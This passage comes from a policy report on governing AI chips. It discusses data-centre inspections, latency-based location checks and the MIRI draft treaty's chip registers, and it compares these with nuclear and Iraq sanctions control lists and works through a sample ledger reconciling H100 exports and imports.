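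On these assumptions, inspectors look like the better use of the money. They also have a chance of finding rented computing, which customs officers don't, because they can ask to see customer contracts and usage records. Their main disadvantage is that they arrive after the goods. If a front company has already sent its servers on to China, an inspection can end its supply but can't bring the servers back, whereas a customs officer can hold a shipment before it gets there. Inspectors could also waste a week counting labels on dummy servers, which were allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

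Inspections require legal access as well as money for staff. Malaysia already carries out verification visits, which MITI describes as regular monitoring of data centres, but American officials need the host government's consent to inspect sites there. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports on a bill, the BIS STRENGTH Act, that would give the US export control agency more staff. More licensing officers would help with the applications that the November rule will generate, but they would not necessarily carry out inspections.

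Location checks could cover many more chips than inspectors can. A trusted server sends a message to the accelerator, which signs a reply with its built-in cryptographic key, and the server measures the time between sending the message and receiving the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within four milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres, a range that includes Johor. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but it can look closer only if somebody has copied the key.

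The check needs suitable software or firmware and an owner who keeps the chips connected, so it would be easier to introduce for new products than for hundreds of thousands of accelerators already in use. A chip that stops responding may be in China, in storage or broken. A company in Shenzhen may also be remotely using a chip that responds from Johor every hour, so an inspector would still have to examine the customer records.

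The cheapest useful step would be to publish a table matching customs codes to control classifications and hardware models, which customs officers, inspectors and banks could all use. Most of the staff and money would do more good inspecting data centres than checking shipments at the border. Border checks would matter more in a country that accelerators only pass through, because it has few sites to inspect and its officials may be able to see the hardware only at the airport.

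## How would a list work inside an AI agreement?

No binding international agreement limits AI hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) found that proposals to govern computing power internationally had got no further than early negotiation. But researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt work on superintelligence, have published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban AI training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and place almost all AI chips under monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

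The United States and China, the two governments that matter most to such a treaty, have begun to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that after the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one calls it the "AI Dialogue". Both governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents.

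In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next talks, in Shenzhen, would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgment in control and set up the incident channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. None of these aims would limit hardware. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can bear.

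Still, the incident channel needs some of the same groundwork as a hardware list. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. A shared list would start in roughly the same way, with each government making its companies report accelerators and the two then agreeing on which ones to tell each other about.

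### Lists against outsiders and lists among members

The United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom wrote the Common High Priority List to keep the listed goods from Russia, which had no say in it. The members of an AI agreement could write a similar list to keep AI hardware from countries that stay outside the agreement. They could also apply a list to one another, and then the governments being monitored would help write it.

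The MIRI draft contains rules of both kinds. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them. They would also need permission from the treaty's technical body to sell non-members any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. Factories have used that process since about 2011, so the rule would cover chips for phones, cars and home routers.

A list like the Common High Priority List would be most useful here, because officials couldn't check so many goods equally closely. Accelerators and high-bandwidth memory would be at the top. But the 28-nanometre rule may well be too broad for negotiators to accept.

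The draft presumes that sales of AI chips between members will be approved. Each transfer would require 14 days' notice to the technical body and its approval, and its inspectors could watch. Any set of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Every 90 days, each member would update a register of these facilities, listing the type, number and location of the chips and their serial numbers where available. The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave.

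For the trader in Johor who wants to send 64 H200s to Shenzhen, the listing would mean two weeks' notice and an entry in a register if Malaysia and China were both members. If China were not a member, it would normally mean a refusal. Companies and governments will contest every entry if being on the list blocks a sale, but they will accept a fairly long list if it only creates paperwork.

Scher and colleagues define AI chips only in general terms and leave the exact definition to an annex that nobody has written. A priority list would go in that annex. Each government would like a threshold that covers its rival's main chip but not its own. A limit of 14,000 TPP per chip, for example, would cover Nvidia's H100, at about 15,800, but not Huawei's Ascend 910C, at roughly 12,500. The draft partly avoids this dispute by limiting the total capacity of a cluster, so the maker of a slower chip could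 only put a few more of them in each undeclared cluster.

### Three earlier lists

Governments have written shared lists for similar tasks before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which 48 governments including the United States, Russia and China coordinate their nuclear exports, keeps such lists. The Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) more information and access than its basic inspection agreements do, also contains them. The Goods Review List governed what Iraq could buy under UN sanctions.

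| List | Who could amend it | What a listing triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group trigger list (1978) | Member governments, by consensus | The exporting government had to make sure that IAEA safeguards would apply |
| Annex II of the Additional Protocol (1997) | The IAEA's Board of Governors, advised by experts | The exporting government reported each export, and the importing one confirmed it if asked |
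| Goods Review List for Iraq (2002) | The UN Security Council | A committee of the Council had to review the contract |

The United States and China can share a technical list of sensitive goods, as they have done with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's trigger list since China joined the group in 2004. But that list mostly covers equipment specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had equipped a secret weapons programme partly with general-purpose machine tools and electronics, and in 1992 the group added a separate list of dual-use goods. An AI list that named only accelerators would leave a similar gap, because it would omit the switches that connect them.

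The group's other troubles had little to do with the technical quality of its list. In 2003 officials intercepted Libya-bound centrifuge parts made by a factory in Malaysia, which wasn't a member and so wasn't bound by the group's rules. In 2008, at American urging, the members exempted India from the requirement that buyers accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. A suppliers' group works as long as nearly all suppliers belong to it and want the same thing. AI chips come from few suppliers today, but Ansari warns that this concentration is ending.

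Annex II is the closest precedent for a list among members, because a state that accepts the protocol reports its own exports. Every quarter it tells the IAEA what listed equipment it has exported, how much, when, and where the buyer will use it. The IAEA can then ask the importing state to confirm the details.

The rules also make the annex easy to amend. Scher and colleagues model their treaty's Executive Council on the IAEA's Board, but the Board has 35 members, none with a veto. A majority can change the annex, and the change takes effect four months later. Yet the Board appears never to have used this power, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which needs consensus, has revised its trigger list many times. Exporters' governments run the suppliers' group and need a current list for licensing, which probably matters more than the voting rule. The protocol's bigger weakness is that states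 can refuse it or, as Iran did in February 2021, stop applying it.

The Goods Review List resembles the Common High Priority List in that the country it restricted, Iraq, did not write it. It is useful here because the United States, Russia and China had to agree on it despite very different interests in Iraq. From 1996 the UN let Iraq sell oil and buy civilian goods with the proceeds, but any member of the Security Council's sanctions committee could put a contract on hold. By the spring of 2002, contracts worth about $5 billion were on hold. In May the Council replaced this system with a list of more than 300 pages. UN staff and weapons inspectors had ten working days to check a contract, and if it contained nothing on the list, Iraq could go ahead with the purchase.

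The main achievement of the Goods Review List was to get ordinary goods moving again. An AI list could also keep ordinary goods moving if the members agreed that anything not on it, such as a gaming PC, needed no notice. The Security Council amended the Goods Review List once, in December 2002, with Russia and Syria abstaining. The invasion of Iraq came three months later, so nobody knows how well the system would have worked over a longer period.

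The reviewers checked goods for possible military uses, which could not stop Iraq from cheating in other ways. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, concluded in 2005 that Iraq had collected about $1.8 billion in illegal surcharges and kickbacks from its trading partners. One of the biggest cases involved inflated transport fees for Australian wheat, a product no weapons expert would have put on a list. The equivalent in an AI agreement might be a correctly declared data centre that rents its chips to somebody who isn't allowed to use them.

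### A worked ledger

The reporting rule in Annex II suggests how members of an AI agreement could use a list day to day. Each government would report its listed hardware, and a technical office would compare the reports chip by chip. This comparison would be more detailed than mirror statistics, which compare values or quantities under broad customs codes.

In an invented example, A and B are both members of the agreement, and B had no H100s before this quarter. A reports sending 10,000 H100s to B. B reports receiving 9,200, and its declared data centres hold 8,900.

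| Gap | Innocent explanations | Guilty explanations | Who asks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 between A's exports and B's imports | In transit; rerouted to another member; entered as ordinary computers | Diverted on the way; concealed on arrival; never meant for B | A's export office asks the seller and carrier; B's customs service asks the buyer |
| 300 between B's imports and its data centres | In a warehouse or repair shop; in sets too small to declare | Resold abroad; installed in a secret data centre | B's authorities ask the buyer; the technical body's inspectors check the answer |

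The gap of 800 may only reflect the time between departure and registration. If A ships 10,000 accelerators evenly over a quarter, it sends about 770 a week, so a one-week delay would account for nearly the whole gap. The missing serial numbers should then appear in B's next report. If the figures covered a full year, 800 would be about four weeks' shipments, and four weeks is a long delay for goods that usually travel by air.

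The serial numbers also help before the next report arrives. The office can wait for that report if all 800 accelerators left A in the last days of the quarter, but not if they left throughout the quarter with the same freight company. If they were in 100 servers with eight accelerators each, a clerk in B may have entered them as ordinary computers.

Comparing totals alone would miss some diversion. If a data centre in B secretly sold 500 of its H100s and replaced them with 500 older chips from elsewhere, its total would still be correct. An inspector therefore has to match serial numbers with the register. The inspector also has to test that the chips work, because dummy servers were allegedly used in the Super Micro case.

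The second gap, 3% of what B received, is much more worrying here than in an ordinary stock check, where many companies would accept it. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations, under realistic but optimistic assumptions. On the same assumptions, 300 H100s would need about 39 days. They argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, so the office should set its tolerance as a number of chips.

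B's innocent explanations are fairly easy to test. If the 300 chips are in sets of no more than 16, they must be in at least 19 different places, and B should be able to name those places. If the chips are broken, under the draft they still count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction, so a company couldn't write off chips as scrap and then sell them.

If the explanations don't satisfy A, it can raise a formal concern under the draft treaty. B has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to respond. A can then ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, which B must allow within 24 hours of the order. But the treaty's Executive Council has to order the inspection by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China. This works if B is Malaysia, but if B is China or the United States, it can block the inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention has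 a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it.

Neither A nor B could produce such a ledger alone. Avellar and Grunewald note that following chips after a foreign company buys them may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it requires that company's records and perhaps a visit. An agreement would provide this cooperation. Avellar and Grunewald also rate checks of export papers as not very effective on their own, so the count in the data centres matters more than either customs report.

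### Chips that never cross a border

A Huawei accelerator made in a Chinese factory and used in a Chinese data centre never appears in a customs declaration. Most of Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so even those used in American data centres cross a border. A ledger built only on customs reports would therefore record the American stock much more completely than the Chinese one, and the United States could reasonably refuse to take part.

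The MIRI draft would begin counting at the factory. Inspectors would follow the production of logic chips and HBM, and then packaging, testing and assembly. This allows a check that isn't possible with customs data. Suppose a packaging plant receives 60,000 HBM stacks and reports making 8,000 accelerators with six stacks each. That accounts for 48,000 stacks. The other 12,000 should be in storage or have been scrapped. If they aren't accounted for, the plant may have made 2,000 unreported accelerators.

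Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and it might not be able to sign. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement with the IAEA, which inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States.

Factory monitoring also can't count chips that already exist. For these, the draft relies on mandatory declarations, which officials would compare with several years of sales records from chipmakers, server builders and distributors. Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. Ansari notes that infrared images can show their heat, but power use alone doesn't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

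Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even if the 300 accelerators missing from the ledger were all at one site, agencies couldn't count on finding it. For chips made and used in the same country, then, the list would define what inspectors count instead of helping customs officers, and its value would depend almost entirely on whether governments let inspectors into the factories.

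### Company secrets

Chipmakers don't want competitors to know who buys their products and in what quantities. Governments protect this information too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the United States keeps individual export filings confidential for commercial and national security reasons.

The MIRI draft handles commercial secrets poorly. It requires the technical body to protect them, but also to pass everything it receives to the United States and China unfiltered. The Chinese government would get Nvidia's sales records, and the US government would get Huawei's. The rule exists because neither government would trust a summary written by someone else, but it is hard to imagine either company or its government agreeing to it.

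A ledger needs only the model, serial number, date and location of each chip, not the price or the contract. Members could also scramble the serial numbers with the same secret key, which the technical office wouldn't have. The office could then see which scrambled numbers match without learning which chips they belong to. It would ask for the names of the buyer and seller only when a number had no match. In the example, it would request names for 1,100 chips instead of 10,000.

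This would still reveal some information, because inspectors have to know where the data centres are, including those that belong to armies and intelligence agencies. The draft allows less intrusive methods at military and intelligence sites. Triolo told VOA that how long the planned incident channel lasts would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An incident report reveals far less than a register of a country's accelerators.

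### Changing the list

A fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways. Ordinary products become faster, so the threshold covers more of them. Developers also learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, so hardware below the threshold becomes more dangerous.

The second problem could make any list ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was the year before. If so, their limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and a single RTX 4090 gaming card after three and a half years. The draft tries to prevent this by banning research that makes training more efficient. Such a ban would be much harder to verify than a count of chips, but no rule for amending the list can replace it.

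Faster products are easier to handle, provided the members can agree to amend the list. Under the draft, the technical body proposes changes to technical definitions, and the United States or China can veto them. In an emergency, the body's director can immediately change how large an undeclared cluster may be, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, so a government that dislikes the change can defeat it by doing nothing. The director can't use this power to change the definition of an AI chip, and so couldn't add a new kind of accelerator that the annex had missed.

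Members could reduce the damage from vetoes by deciding in advance what needs a vote. For accelerators, the Council would vote only on a threshold, and any new accelerator above it could join the list automatically on the day its maker starts selling it. For other additions, such as a new type of memory, the technical body's proposal could take effect unless the Council voted it down, as with inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

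Any such rule takes power away from the governments that can block changes today, and they would have to accept it when they sign. They are more likely to accept it for a register among members, where a mistaken entry creates some paperwork for a company until somebody corrects it, than for a list of export bans against outsiders, where a mistake could shut the company out of a market. It would make sense to let additions to the register take effect automatically and keep the veto for export bans, even if the two lists gradually diverge.
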